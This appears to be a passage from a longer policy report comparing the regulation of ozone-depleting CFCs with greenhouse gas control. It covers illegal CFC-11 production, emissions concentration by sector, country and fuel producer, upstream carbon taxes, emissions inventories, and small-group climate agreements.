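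*A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, published in 2021, estimated that emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes (±6,000) in a single year, to about 52,000 tonnes, close to their level in 2008–2012. Chipperfield and colleagues found that eastern China's emissions in 2019 were 10,000 tonnes below their 2014–2017 level, which would explain about 60 per cent of the global fall. Old foam does not suddenly stop leaking, so the speed of the drop is further evidence that there had been new production, which was then shut down. Producers faced inspections and bad publicity at the same time, so the drop does not show which had more effect.

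Because the rise was short, it should delay the ozone layer's return to its 1980 level by only 0.4 to 1.3 years globally, and by 0.5 to 3.1 years over the Antarctic. Foam made during those years will keep leaking CFCs, and Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that it may have added as much as 112,000 tonnes to the stock in eastern China.

### Why the official figures missed it

Governments report their own production to the treaty's secretariat, and the original agreement set up no international system to monitor it (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 29 November*, 1999). The Fund paid for independent checks, but only of the companies and plants in its agreements. A verifier could confirm that workers had dismantled a registered factory without learning about an unregistered one nearby. The small number of legal producers made the reports easy to check but did not prevent new producers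 from starting up, because the chemistry was simple.

Air measurements include gas from every source, legal or not, but they are slow to reveal a problem. Emissions began rising in 2013, and scientists published the finding five years later, by which time companies had probably made hundreds of thousands of tonnes of the gas. Monitoring stations also cannot identify individual factories, so investigators and local inspectors had to find the companies involved.

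China's illegal producers also happened to be upwind of a good monitoring station. Chipperfield and colleagues give regional CFC-11 estimates for East Asia, the United States, Australia, India and Europe, and note that relatively few parts of the world have such measurements. Most of Africa, South America, the Middle East and central Asia are missing, and western China is too far from the coastal stations for its emissions to be measured well. If the same factories had been in one of these places, the global network would still have detected the slowdown in CFC-11's decline, but scientists could have determined little more than which hemisphere the emissions came from.

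### Gas that the limits do not cover

Factories can still make unlimited amounts of controlled substances for use as feedstock, because governments assumed that converting these substances into other chemicals would destroy them before they could escape. The largest example is HCFC-22, which companies turn into Teflon and similar plastics. Making HCFC-22 also produces HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas that some Chinese plants were venting, according to EIA's *China deal will prevent 8bn tonnes of greenhouse gases*.

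Feedstock production has grown in recent years, as companies make more of these plastics and more of the newer refrigerants, so even a low leakage rate matters more than it used to. If the world's factories converted a million tonnes of controlled substances a year and 2 per cent escaped, they would emit 20,000 tonnes a year. That is more than the rise in CFC-11 emissions that caused alarm, although the effect on ozone would depend on which substances leaked.

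The exemption also makes cheating harder to recognise. Carbon tetrachloride is the starting point for CFC-11, but it also has many legal uses as a feedstock, so a delivery to a chemical plant is not suspicious in itself. Global emissions of carbon tetrachloride barely fell between 2010 and 2019, and for many years they have been higher than scientists expected.

UNEP says that under the Fund's 2013 agreement with China on HCFCs, plants that receive funding may not switch to making HCFCs as feedstock. But a plant that never received funding can still make as much feedstock as it can sell, and an inspector who finds it running has to trace where the gas went.

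## Greenhouse gas emissions counted by sector, site, country and fuel producer

The number of greenhouse gas sources, like the number of CFC sources, depends heavily on where one counts them. There are billions of emitters if everyone who drives a car, lights a stove or keeps a cow is included. But a single coal-fired power station can emit as much as several hundred thousand cars, and China, the United States, India and the European Union together emit more than the rest of the world.

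### By gas and sector

Officials add up different gases by converting each into carbon dioxide equivalent, the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming, usually over a hundred years. The world emitted 55 billion tonnes on this measure in 2025, according to EDGAR, the European Union's emissions database, as reported in Argus Media's *Global GHG emissions reached fresh high in 2025* (2026). Carbon dioxide made up 73.8 per cent, methane 17.6 per cent, nitrous oxide 5.3 per cent and fluorinated gases, which include HFCs, 3.3 per cent.

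Most of the carbon dioxide comes from burning fuel. Power stations emit nearly 30 per cent of all greenhouse gases and a larger share of the carbon dioxide from energy. That share was 42 per cent in 2018, according to a table by the economist Gilbert Metcalf, with 25 per cent from transport, 23 per cent from industry, 6 per cent from homes and 3 per cent from commercial buildings. In China, electricity accounted for 52 per cent and transport for 10 per cent, compared with 38 and 36 per cent in the United States.

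Homes have a small share because this table assigns emissions to the place where the fuel burns. A family that heats its house with electricity adds to the power station's total. Power stations and industry together produced almost two-thirds of the world's energy-related carbon dioxide, and they usually burn fuel at fixed sites that inspectors can visit.

### By final source

A sector can consist of a few large sources or millions of small ones. *The Design of a Carbon Tax* (Metcalf and Weisbach, 2009) gives counts of each kind of source in the United States, mostly from 2006 to 2008, along with their total emissions. Dividing emissions by the number of sources gives a rough average per source.

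| American source | Number | Emissions, million tonnes | Average per source, tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel mills | 23 | 49 | 2.1 million |
| Coal-fired generating units | 1,470 | about 1,900 | 1.3 million |
| Cement plants | 116 | 46 | 390,000 |
| Landfills | 1,800 | 126 | 70,000 |
| Motor vehicles | 247 million | about 1,200 | 4.8 |

The steel and cement figures leave out emissions from the fuel those plants burn. The vehicle average is a little low because it divides emissions from personal driving by all registered vehicles, including lorries. One coal unit emitted about as much as 270,000 cars, and the 1,470 coal units produced more than a quarter of American emissions. Some large sources also share owners. For example, 39 companies owned all the cement plants.

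The average farm emits less than a landfill and more than a car. In the United States, cattle digestion, manure and farmed soils produced about 440 million tonnes across roughly two million farms, or about 200 tonnes per farm. An inspector could visit a farm, but its emissions do not leave through a chimney where a meter could measure them.

"Billions of emitters" therefore fairly describes cars, stoves and livestock, but a government can list the sources in power generation and heavy industry by name. Metcalf and Weisbach expect farming and deforestation to account for a larger share of emissions in developing countries, so the problem is probably harder worldwide than it looks from the American figures.

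### By country

China emitted 29.5 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases in 2025, the United States 11.1, India 8.3, the European Union 5.8, Russia 4.8 and Indonesia 2.5, according to EDGAR. The first three together emitted 48.9 per cent, and all six emitted 62 per cent.

According to EU Reporter, the eight largest emitters, counting the European Union as one, produced 66.2 per cent of emissions in 2024, and 18 countries and regions each produced more than 1 per cent. The smallest of the eight produced 2 per cent, so the ninth and tenth must each have produced between 1 and 2 per cent. The ten largest therefore produced 68 to 70 per cent.

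The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for greenhouse gas emissions by country in 2025 is between 1,130 and 1,220, equivalent to eight or nine equal emitters. For CFC production in 1986 it was at least 2,670, equivalent to fewer than four equal producers, because the European Community and the United States together made 72 per cent. Greenhouse gas emissions are less concentrated, but a deal among a few large countries could still cover most of them.

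An agreement among the eight largest emitters would leave out the countries that produce the remaining third of emissions, which together emit more than China. Emissions are rising in many of these countries. Over the past decade, emissions fell by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes in 63 countries and rose by 7.2 billion in 124, according to UNEP figures summarized in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

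The ranking changes little if one counts only fossil carbon dioxide, which governments can measure best. In the latest Global Carbon Budget, an annual assessment by climate scientists, China accounts for 32 per cent of these emissions, the United States 13, India 8 and the European Union 6, according to CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026).

### By fuel producer

The smallest counts come from Carbon Majors, a database of the largest producers of oil, gas, coal and cement. Richard Heede of the Climate Accountability Institute released it in 2013, and the British think tank InfluenceMap now maintains it. In the latest edition, 32 companies accounted for more than half of the world's fossil carbon dioxide emissions in 2024, down from 36 a year earlier and 38 five years earlier, according to Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies*. In an earlier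 edition, 57 producers accounted for 80 per cent of carbon dioxide emissions from 2016 to 2022, according to Smithsonian magazine's *80 Percent of Global CO2 Emissions Come From Just 57 Companies*.

These shares exclude most methane, nitrous oxide and emissions from deforestation. Fossil carbon dioxide makes up about two-thirds of all greenhouse gas emissions, so the 32 companies account for about a third of the total.

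| Level | Greenhouse gases | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| Sector | Power: nearly 30% of emissions, 2025 | Aerosols: 51% of European Community use of CFC-11 and CFC-12, 1987 |
| Final source | 247 million vehicles and 1,470 coal units in the United States | 1,867 million spray cans filled in the European Community, 1977 |
| Country | Ten largest emitters: 68–70%, 2024 | European Community and United States: 72% of production, 1986 |
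| Producer | 57 producers: 80% of carbon dioxide, 2016–2022 | At most 18 groups: at least four-fifths of CFC-11 and CFC-12, 1981 |

By this count, it takes about three times as many producers to cover four-fifths of the carbon dioxide as it took for the two main CFCs. That gap is much smaller than the one between twenty chemical companies and a billion households. But DuPont alone had nearly a quarter of the world's CFC capacity, while the 32 fuel and cement companies average less than 2 per cent of carbon dioxide each. If a government tried to reduce emissions through producers, no single company's change of mind could matter as much as DuPont's did.

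### What a producer's share means

InfluenceMap's *The Carbon Majors Database* includes in each producer's total the emissions from its own operations and from burning the products it sells. Suppose a company pumps a million barrels of oil a day. Burning a barrel releases about 430 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so a year's output could release 157 million tonnes. If 8 per cent of the oil goes into asphalt and plastics that are never burned, the figure falls to 144 million. If the company's own pumps, flares and leaks add 15 million tonnes, its total is 159 million, about nine-tenths of it from customers burning the oil.

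A coal company, the power station that burned its coal and the country where the station stands could each report the same tonne of emissions. Each count is valid by itself, but adding them would count that tonne three times.

Counting emissions by fuel producer identifies companies that could cut emissions by producing less, but the effect of a cut also depends on their competitors. If a company that produces 4 per cent of the world's oil closed its wells and others replaced 60 per cent of the missing supply, world oil use would fall by only 1.6 per cent. DuPont similarly worried that its European competitors would replace the CFCs it stopped making.

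State ownership makes the producers even harder to regulate. According to the Irish Examiner's *Only 32 fossil fuel firms account for half of world's CO2 emissions*, states own 17 of the 20 largest emitters in the latest edition, and Saudi Aramco is the largest of these. A government that owns an oil company would have to regulate a source of its own revenue. France was in a similar position in the CFC negotiations, as the majority owner of Atochem's parent company. But CFCs were a minor business for most of their producers, while some governments depend on oil for much of their budget.

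The Carbon Majors database, which goes back to 1854, attributes more than 70 per cent of historical carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement to 78 corporate and state producers. People have used it as evidence in lawsuits over climate damage (Climate Attribution, *Carbon Majors*, 2026). A producer's share is good evidence of how much carbon it brought to market, but how much blame it deserves also depends on what its managers knew at the time, whether they tried to delay regulation, and whether customers had other fuels to burn. A mine owner in 1880 and an oil company in 2020 could therefore have equal totals but deserve very different amounts of blame.

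### Regulating fuel before anyone burns it

Fossil fuels are even better suited to upstream limits than CFCs were, because a tonne of a given fuel releases almost the same amount of carbon dioxide wherever and whenever someone burns it. Metcalf and Weisbach argue that a government should therefore tax the fuel at the point between extraction and the customer where the fewest taxpayers would have to pay and the least fuel would escape the tax.

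| Fuel | Where to collect the tax | American collection points |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | Mines | 1,438 |
| Oil | Refineries | 146 |
| Gas | The 500 largest well operators | 500 |
| Imported gas | Pipeline border crossings and liquefied gas terminals | 55 |

These add up to 2,139 collection points. Covering petrol and other refined products imported through ports would require some more, because collection at refineries would miss them. Metcalf and Weisbach conclude that fewer than 3,000 collection points could cover 80 per cent of American greenhouse gas emissions.

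The choice of where to apply a tax matters most for natural gas. The United States had almost 450,000 producing wells, but the 500 largest operators produced more than 93 per cent of the gas. Instead of taxing operators, a government could tax the 530 large processing plants, which remove water and impurities before the gas enters a pipeline. This would cover gas from small operators, but some gas is dry enough to go straight into the pipeline and would not be taxed.

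Taxing oil at refineries instead of vehicles would cut the number of collection points from 247 million to 146. Taxing coal at mines instead of power plants would barely reduce the number, because there are 1,438 mines and 1,470 generating units that burn most of the coal. Metcalf and Weisbach still prefer to tax coal at the mines, partly because mine owners could also pay tax on the methane that escapes during mining.

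*Pro Growth Carbon Tax* (2019), a policy paper in favour of such a tax, gives slightly different figures, with about 2,300 sources covering 80 per cent of emissions and about 6,000 covering nearly 90 per cent. On average, each of the first 2,300 would cover about thirteen times as much as each of the next 3,700. The last tenth of emissions would presumably be even harder to cover, since it includes most farms.

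Two or three thousand taxpayers is many more than the five CFC producers and few importers that the EPA supervised, but it is still a small number for a tax office. Many of them already file returns. American coal producers pay a tax that funds compensation for miners with lung disease, oil producers pay into a fund for cleaning up spills, and gas well operators pay state taxes on what they extract.

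When Metcalf and Weisbach wrote, however, no carbon pricing scheme applied this far upstream. The European Union's trading system covered power stations and large factories. Metcalf and Weisbach suggest that its designers may have wanted to leave out transport because European drivers already paid high fuel taxes, and that giving permits to large emitters may have helped win their support. Governments could have chosen a simpler system, so administrative difficulty alone cannot explain why they did not regulate more of their emissions.

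### Emissions that a fuel tax would miss

Fuel used on international flights is one gap. The treaty on civil aviation prohibits governments from taxing the fuel already on board an arriving aircraft, so an airline could avoid a tax by filling up in another country. Ships can do the same. Worldwide, international flights emitted nearly twice as much as domestic ones.

Some other emissions come from a small number of sites, so a government could add them to the tax separately. Chemical reactions in cement and steel plants release carbon dioxide beyond what comes from the fuel, but the United States had only 139 of these plants. The EPA estimated that a tax of $45 a tonne would eliminate more than 80 per cent of landfill emissions, because operators can collect the methane and burn it.

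Cattle are more difficult. Microbes in a cow's stomach produce methane during digestion, and the amount depends on the cow's feed. Metcalf and Weisbach suggest taxing each animal based on the average emissions for its type, with a lower rate for farmers who can prove they use feed that reduces methane. The EPA estimated that farmers could cut these emissions by 6.4 per cent at no cost and by 21.4 per cent at $45 a tonne, so most of the emissions would remain even at a fairly high price.

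Nitrous oxide from soil is even harder, because emissions depend on the soil's texture, the crop, drainage and ploughing, and nobody can meter them field by field. Artificial fertiliser accounts for only about 20 per cent of American nitrous oxide emissions. A fertiliser tax is easy to collect from manufacturers, but farmers might spread more manure instead, which also releases nitrous oxide. The tax could even encourage farmers to keep more cattle by making manure more valuable.

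Forests raise a different problem because paying or charging their owners requires an agreed starting point. Suppose a forest absorbs 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, but would absorb 150 if its owner left it alone. The government could pay the owner for the 100 tonnes or charge for the missing 50. The owner will argue for the starting point that leads to payment.

A tax could cover some of the gas industry's methane leaks. About a quarter of the methane from the American gas system escaped at the wells, where Metcalf and Weisbach thought a tax was unrealistic. The rest escaped during processing, storage and transport. A government could measure the gas entering and leaving a pipeline and tax the difference.

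These gaps are larger worldwide than in the United States. Burning fossil fuels produced 80 per cent of American emissions in 2006, but fossil carbon dioxide makes up only about two-thirds of the world total. Even a perfect rule at every mine, refinery and gas field in the world would miss about a third of emissions, including the methane and nitrous oxide from farms and 5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from deforestation and other land-use changes.

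### Who pays

A tax collected from 146 refineries would still affect every driver. At $25 a tonne, a rate Metcalf and Weisbach use in one example, a refinery would owe about $11 on a barrel of oil. If it passed on the full amount, petrol would cost about 25 cents a gallon more. Critics can reasonably object that collecting the tax upstream changes who pays it to the government but leaves just as many people worse off.

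Metcalf and Weisbach agree that who bears the cost of a carbon tax does not depend on who sends the payment to the government, so they choose the point where the tax is cheapest to collect. To deal with the burden, they would use most of the revenue to cut income or payroll taxes so that rich and poor pay about the same shares of total taxes as before. They expected a carbon tax to raise around $100 billion a year, or about $330 per American. If the government returned all of it in equal payments, someone with average fuel use would roughly break even and someone who used less would gain.

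Metcalf and Weisbach's plan would leave some people worse off, particularly coal miners. The coal industry added $11 billion to the American economy in 2005, about half of it in pay, so its workers could lose at most about $5.5 billion a year. Compensating them in full would take about a twentieth of the plan's revenue, and Metcalf and Weisbach think temporary help would be enough.

The Congressional Research Service's *Attaching a Price to Greenhouse Gas Emissions with a Carbon Tax* describes a trade-off between using carbon tax revenue to reduce the cost to the economy as a whole and using it to protect particular groups, such as poor households. For example, revenue spent on lowering income tax is not available for families that earn too little to pay any.

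Voters must also notice the refund and believe it will last. Some people argue for taxing fuel at the pump because drivers would then see the tax and respond to it. Metcalf and Weisbach answer that fuel companies would probably advertise the tax anyway. If they are right, drivers would know exactly what the tax cost them each time they filled up, while the cut in income tax would be easy to overlook.

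CFC and greenhouse gas regulation differ more clearly in total cost than in the number of people who pay. CFCs also had many users, but at the 1980s price of about $1.50 a kilogram, all the CFCs in American companies' allowances were worth less than $500 million a year, or about $2 per person. If substitutes had cost ten times as much and users had needed the same quantity, the extra cost would have been about $18 per person a year. That is a small fraction of the cost of a carbon tax before refunds, and most people would have paid it only through a slightly higher price for a refrigerator or a car.

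### Keeping track of emissions

Most estimates of carbon dioxide emissions start with fuel records. The calculation multiplies the amount of fuel by its carbon content, then subtracts the carbon that isn't burned. Fuel is expensive and heavily taxed, so sellers and buyers keep records of it. A given fuel's carbon content per unit of energy varies little. The four American grades of coal release between 93.5 and 103.6 kilograms of carbon dioxide per million British thermal units, so an official who didn't know the grade and assumed the midpoint would be wrong by at most about 5 per cent. Missing fuel records would cause much larger errors.

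Governments report their emissions to the United Nations in national inventories. Developed and former communist countries, known as Annex I countries, have done this for decades. Their combined emissions, excluding forests and land use, have fallen 31 per cent since 1990, according to UNFCCC's *National greenhouse gas inventory data for the period 1990–2024* (2026). Developing countries have reported less often, which leaves considerable gaps for outside researchers to fill. Some of these countries are large emitters. India is the third-largest, and its emissions grew by more tonnes in 2024 than any other country's, according to Mongabay-India's *India recorded world's largest absolute rise in emissions, finds UNEP* (2025).

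Global greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 were 55 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent according to EDGAR, 58.4 billion according to UNEP and 60.6 billion according to Climate TRACE (2026), an independent inventory. The difference between the highest and lowest totals is nearly as large as American emissions. The three may not cover the same sources, and methane explains a good part of the gap. Climate TRACE's 413 million tonnes of methane equal about 11.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide at the common rate of 28 to 1, about 2 billion more than EDGAR's figure for methane.

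UNEP gives an error range of 5.5 billion tonnes either way, or 9 per cent, compared with the CFC producers' own error estimate of just over 1 per cent. UNEP's estimate for 2025 is 0.16 billion tonnes lower than for 2024, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), while EDGAR and Climate TRACE both found increases of less than 1 per cent. As with CFC-11, a change is easier to estimate than a total, but estimates of changes this small are too uncertain to show whether world emissions rose or fell.

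Agreement between inventories is weaker evidence of accuracy than it may seem. EDGAR's *2025 report* (2025) calls its estimates independent, and they do not rely on governments' own inventories. But its compilers start from statistics on fuel use and other activities, so if a country under-reported its coal use, both EDGAR's estimate and the country's own inventory could be too low.

Air samples are a weaker check on carbon dioxide emissions than on CFC-11 emissions, because land and oceans absorb a large and changing share of carbon dioxide. Over the past decade they took up 49 per cent of human emissions. At that rate, about 22 billion of the 43.3 billion tonnes projected for 2026 would stay in the air. The Global Carbon Budget instead projects a rise in concentration of 2.2 parts per million, equivalent to about 17 billion tonnes. The difference of 5 billion tonnes comes from forests,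 soils and seas, and is as large as American fossil emissions for the year. Swings of this size would mask a few hundred million tonnes hidden by one country.

Satellites can also be used to check methane emissions. Methane absorbs particular wavelengths of infrared light, so a large leak appears in an image as a plume of air containing extra methane. Analysts estimate the leak rate from the amount of extra methane in the plume and how quickly the wind is carrying it away. If a plume ten kilometres long holds 10 tonnes of methane and the wind is blowing at 20 kilometres an hour, the gas takes half an hour to travel the length of the plume, so the leak is releasing about 20 tonnes an hour. If the wind was actually blowing at 15 kilometres an hour, the true rate was 15 tonnes an hour, and the estimate is a third too high.

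The bigger uncertainty is often how long a leak lasts. A leak of 20 tonnes an hour would release 480 tonnes in a day and 14,400 in a month, and a satellite that passes only occasionally may miss both its start and its end. But a satellite image can locate the well or pipeline responsible, whereas the monitoring station on Jeju could not locate the illegal CFC-11 factories in eastern China. Satellites may therefore help with the leaks at gas wells that Metcalf and Weisbach, writing in 2009, considered beyond the reach of a tax. They are much less useful for cattle and rice fields, whose methane is spread too thinly to form a distinct plume.

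## Climate deals among a few large emitting countries

The ten largest emitters produce more than two-thirds of the world's greenhouse gases, so a deal among them could in principle cover most emissions. Diplomats and academics call this approach minilateralism: a small group negotiates first, and other countries join later. Governments have tried versions of it since 2005.

### The case for starting small

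In his 2009 essay *Minilateralism*, the journalist Moisés Naím proposed that negotiations on a problem include the smallest number of countries that could have the largest effect on it. For climate change he put the number at about 20, because the 20 largest polluters emitted 75 per cent of greenhouse gases. He pointed out that many of the 184 countries that had ratified the Kyoto Protocol had missed their targets.

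In a 2010 lecture, *The New Politics of Climate Change*, the political scientist David Victor proposed starting with about a dozen countries. Twelve countries form 66 pairs, compared with 19,503 in a worldwide treaty, but his argument depends more on what governments can honestly promise than on these numbers. Cutting carbon dioxide means rebuilding energy systems, and no government knows how fast it can do that, so a promise to reach an exact emission level is partly a guess. Victor would have governments promise policies instead, because they control those. The Harvard Project on Climate Agreements' *Victor Proposal* describes an earlier version, in which the leaders of twenty key countries would each pledge a package of domestic measures.

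Each government would also say how much more it would do if others made a comparable effort. Suppose three countries with equal emissions would each cut them by 5 per cent alone, but by 15 per cent if the other two did the same. Conditional pledges could then reduce the group's emissions by 15 per cent instead of 5. Victor thinks a small group can more easily tell which offers are genuine.

The European Union made a conditional offer before the Copenhagen climate conference of 2009. It promised to cut emissions by 20 per cent by 2020, or by 30 per cent if other countries followed. It never moved to the higher target because it judged that the others had not done enough. A conditional offer protects a country from acting alone, but it gives reluctant countries no new reason to act.

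Victor's remedy is to give members benefits that outsiders cannot get, such as easier access to each other's markets for low-carbon technology. His model is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which began in the 1940s with 23 countries and grew into the World Trade Organization.

### The countries outside the room

A low-lying island state emits almost nothing and could lose its territory. Under Naím's rule it would have no seat, even though the members would in effect decide how much of its land stays above water. Naím expected excluded countries to call his approach undemocratic, and he answered that the existing talks had stalled and that any country willing to follow the rules could join later. That answer works better for a trade deal than for a climate deal, because an island that joins later accepts a level of warming that others have already chosen. The law blog post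 *Debating “Minilateralism”* (Opinio Juris, 2009) criticized Naím and the bloggers who replied to him for all but ignoring legal questions.

Countries left out of a deal among a few large emitters may object to it, as happened at the Copenhagen conference. After two weeks of fruitless talks, the leaders of the United States, China, India and a few other countries wrote a short political agreement among themselves. Several excluded governments, including Tuvalu's and Bolivia's, objected, and the full conference "took note" of the text instead of adopting it. Its main points still entered the United Nations process a year later.

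The political theorist Robyn Eckersley has proposed a compromise, a council of 8 to 23 members chosen from the most capable, most responsible and most vulnerable countries. It would prepare deals for the full membership to approve. But making a club more representative also makes it less exclusive. In *A minilateral solution for global climate change*, Robert Falkner (2015) replies that including the most vulnerable countries would bring the old disputes into the smaller group.

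Voters may also object to climate deals among a few large emitters. Gampfer (2016), in *Minilateralism or the UNFCCC*, lists features that might make such a club more acceptable to the public, including covering a larger share of emissions and penalizing countries that stay out.

### Sharing gains and dividing costs

Falkner's main criticism is that the number of countries was never the central obstacle. The early GATT members were negotiating an agreement that would make each of them richer fairly soon. In climate talks the large emitters are mostly dividing up costs, and in the short term they share a wish to avoid them. Negotiating in a smaller group does not change what these governments want. The leaders at Copenhagen could agree partly because they left out the hardest question, how much each country would cut its emissions.

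A club could change its members' incentives by paying them to cut emissions or by penalising those who refuse. Falkner doubts that rich countries would pay for large cuts in China or India, which compete with them. The Multilateral Fund could buy out India's CFC makers for $82 million, but buying out India's coal industry would cost far more.

The economist William Nordhaus prefers a penalty, a uniform tariff on everything that members import from non-members. Falkner reports that Nordhaus calculated the tariff would need to be about 2 per cent. Suppose a country exports $500 billion of goods a year to the club, and joining would cost it $8 billion. The tariff would cost it $10 billion, so it should join. If it exported only $100 billion, the tariff would cost it $2 billion and it would do better to stay out. The penalty therefore works only if the members already buy a large share of the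 world's exports, as they did under the Montreal Protocol.

Falkner expects countries targeted by trade measures to fight back. When the European Union (EU) tried to include foreign airlines in its emissions trading system, the United States, China and India all resisted, and the EU suspended the charge for flights to and from other continents. Nobody challenged the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions under world trade rules, largely, he argues, because every major economy had accepted the treaty.

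### What governments tried

| Attempt | Members | Share of world emissions | Main promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific Partnership, 2005–2011 | Australia, China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States; Canada from 2007 | About half | Develop and share cleaner technology |
| Major Economies Forum, from 2009 | 16 countries and the European Union | About four-fifths | Joint technology plans; later, methane cuts |
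| US–China announcement, 2014 | Two | 41% in 2025 | A national target each |
| US–China statement, 2023 | Two | 41% in 2025 | More renewable power; targets covering all greenhouse gases |
| Climate Club, from 2022 | The G7 countries and about 30 others at its full launch | Well under half | Joint work on cutting industrial emissions |

None of the five included a penalty for a member that broke its promises.

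Neither the United States nor Australia had ratified the Kyoto Protocol when they helped found the Asia-Pacific Partnership. According to a partnership fact sheet, eight task forces of officials and companies had more than 100 projects by October 2007, such as burning waste in cement kilns and agreeing on standards for efficient lighting. Each country set its own goals, according to EBSCO's *Asia-Pacific Partnership (APP)*.

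At the first ministers' meeting, the United States and Australia each pledged a little over $50 million for research, Richard Black reported for the BBC in *Pact 'will not reduce emissions'* (2006). The members together emitted more than 20 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, so the two pledges came to about half a cent per tonne.

Australia's foreign minister said the partnership could leave its members' emissions 30 per cent lower in 2050 than they would otherwise have been. That would put emissions below today's level only if they were otherwise forecast to grow by less than 43 per cent. The government agency that produced his figure expected world emissions to double by 2050 even if the partnership succeeded. In *Perspectives on international climate policy*, agency economists Ford, Matysek and colleagues (2006) also credited the partnership only with the potential to slow emissions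 growth.

The United States ended the partnership in 2011, leaving many projects unfinished. Yu (2019), in *Climate Clubs and Global Decarbonization*, blames a shortage of funds and narrow support, since the partnership shut out environmental groups and never won over the European Union. Falkner calls it a laggards' club and finds little discernible effect on emissions. Yu judges it less harshly because later forums copied its methods and took over some of its projects. One of these forums, the Clean Energy Ministerial, has outlived it by concentrating on the help governments wanted with writing energy policy. The copying is evidence that the partnership influenced diplomats, but Yu does not show that the copied methods reduced emissions.

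President Barack Obama started the Major Economies Forum in 2009. At its first summit that July, the leaders recognised the scientific view that warming should not exceed 2°C. The rich members also wanted a goal of halving world emissions by 2050, but China and India would not accept it. The group of seventeen was small enough to agree on a temperature limit, which required no particular country to act, but too large to agree on an emissions goal that implied who would have to make cuts.

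The forum lapsed under Donald Trump, and Joe Biden revived it in 2021. At its meeting that September, the United States and the European Union announced a pledge to cut world methane emissions by 30 per cent from 2020 levels by 2030. More than 100 countries had signed by November, but China, India and Russia had not. Methane emissions were still rising in the mid-2020s. The forum's summits have depended on an American president willing to host them, and none appears to have taken place since Trump returned to office in January 2025.

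### Two countries

The United States and China have come closest to testing Naím's idea with the fewest possible parties. In November 2014, after nine months of private talks, President Barack Obama promised to cut American emissions by 26 to 28 per cent from their 2005 level by 2025. President Xi Jinping promised that China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030 and that non-fossil sources would supply about 20 per cent of its energy by then.

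The announcement made it easier to reach the Paris Agreement a year later, because neither of the two largest emitters could still cite the other's inaction. Falkner, who is sceptical of most claims for small groups, accepts this one. But each of the two governments had chosen its own target, and the Paris Agreement then let every country do the same.

By 2025 American emissions were only about a fifth below their 2005 level, so the United States missed its target. China did better. Non-fossil sources supplied close to 20 per cent of its energy by 2024, six years ahead of schedule, and its carbon dioxide emissions were roughly level in 2024 and 2025. But China had other reasons to build solar panels and wind turbines, including bad air in its cities and a large export industry, so it is hard to say how much the deal with Obama contributed.

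In November 2023 the American and Chinese climate envoys, John Kerry and Xie Zhenhua, met at Sunnylands in California. Their statement supported tripling the world's renewable power capacity by 2030, a goal that almost every country endorsed in Dubai a month later. The G20 had already backed the goal in September, so the two countries were confirming an agreement more than creating one. They also said that their 2035 targets would cover all greenhouse gases. China announced such a target in September 2025, a cut of 7 to 10 per cent from peak emissions. Biden had set an American target before leaving office, but Trump abandoned it.

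China kept its part of the 2023 statement after the United States stopped keeping its own. If China's promise had depended on American action, one would expect China to have withdrawn or weakened it. It seems more likely that each government promised roughly what it already intended to do.

### A club without a tariff

Germany proposed the Climate Club to the other G7 countries in 2022, drawing on Nordhaus's work. The version they adopted has no common carbon price and no tariff on outsiders. The club, led by Germany and Chile, opened fully in December 2023 with 36 members. Members compare ways of measuring emissions from steel and cement, and the club helps developing countries find money and advice for cleaner factories. China, India and Russia, which together emit more than 42 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases, have not joined, and they lose little by staying out because there is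 no tariff.

The European Union went further without the club. Since January 2026, importers of steel, cement, aluminium and a few other goods have owed a charge based on the carbon dioxide released in making them, with the first payments due in 2027. Russia had already challenged the charge at the World Trade Organization, much as Falkner predicted. The Union could act because it already had a carbon price at home and a legal system that binds its members. Falkner expects clubs to work in cases like this, where the members already want roughly the same thing.

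Small groups can also form within one industry. Notes on climate clubs published by RITE, a Japanese research institute, describe groups of governments and companies that emerged in steel, cars and shipping around the Glasgow conference of 2021. The notes suggest that very disruptive changes need small groups of highly motivated pioneers at first. These groups resemble the CFC producers more than the Major Economies Forum does, because they include the companies that would have to change their products. But even if a few willing steelmakers can prove that a new process works, their competitors' emissions may not change.

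### Do smaller groups promise more?

Comparing real agreements cannot settle this, because there are so few of them and governments choose which ones to join. A country that joins a small, ambitious group was probably more willing to cut emissions anyway.

The best-known test is a model in Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015). Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and examined which coalitions would hold together if each region followed its own economic interest. Without penalties, the only stable coalitions made minimal emissions cuts. With a small tariff on outsiders, most regions joined and made substantial cuts. In this model, a coalition's size mattered less than whether regions were penalized for leaving. But the model assumes that the countries paying the tariff do not retaliate, which Falkner considers its least realistic assumption.

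Other researchers have simulated how a club might grow from a few enthusiastic founders. Their results depend on who the founders are, whether they offer extra emissions cuts if others join, and how valuable the members-only benefits are. In the simulations, a club with only two or three large founders could eventually cover much of the world, and it did best when the United States and the European Union started it together. In 2010 Victor also counted the United States among the enthusiastic countries. If founders matter as much as these accounts suggest, the approach depends heavily on US elections.

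### When one member leaves

The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time on 27 January 2026, a year after Trump notified the United Nations. It first left in November 2020 and rejoined under Biden three months later. In January 2026 Trump also ordered a withdrawal from the 1992 climate convention, on which the Paris Agreement is based. Neither treaty imposes a penalty for leaving.

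The Paris Agreement continues without the United States, among countries that produce most of the other 89 per cent of emissions. Smaller groups, chosen because every member is indispensable, are easy to convene but cannot easily replace a member that leaves. A deal between the United States and China ends if either loses interest, and the Major Economies Forum lost its host. The United States had earlier closed the Asia-Pacific Partnership on its own.

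Large treaties are vulnerable to this too, since the remaining members may do less when a rich country stops contributing. But they have more members who might carry on, and their meetings do not depend on one government's invitation.

### A government and a product line

CFCs were a minor product for DuPont, and its managers controlled the plants. So once they decided to stop making CFCs, they could choose an end date and know roughly how many tonnes the company would produce each year until then.

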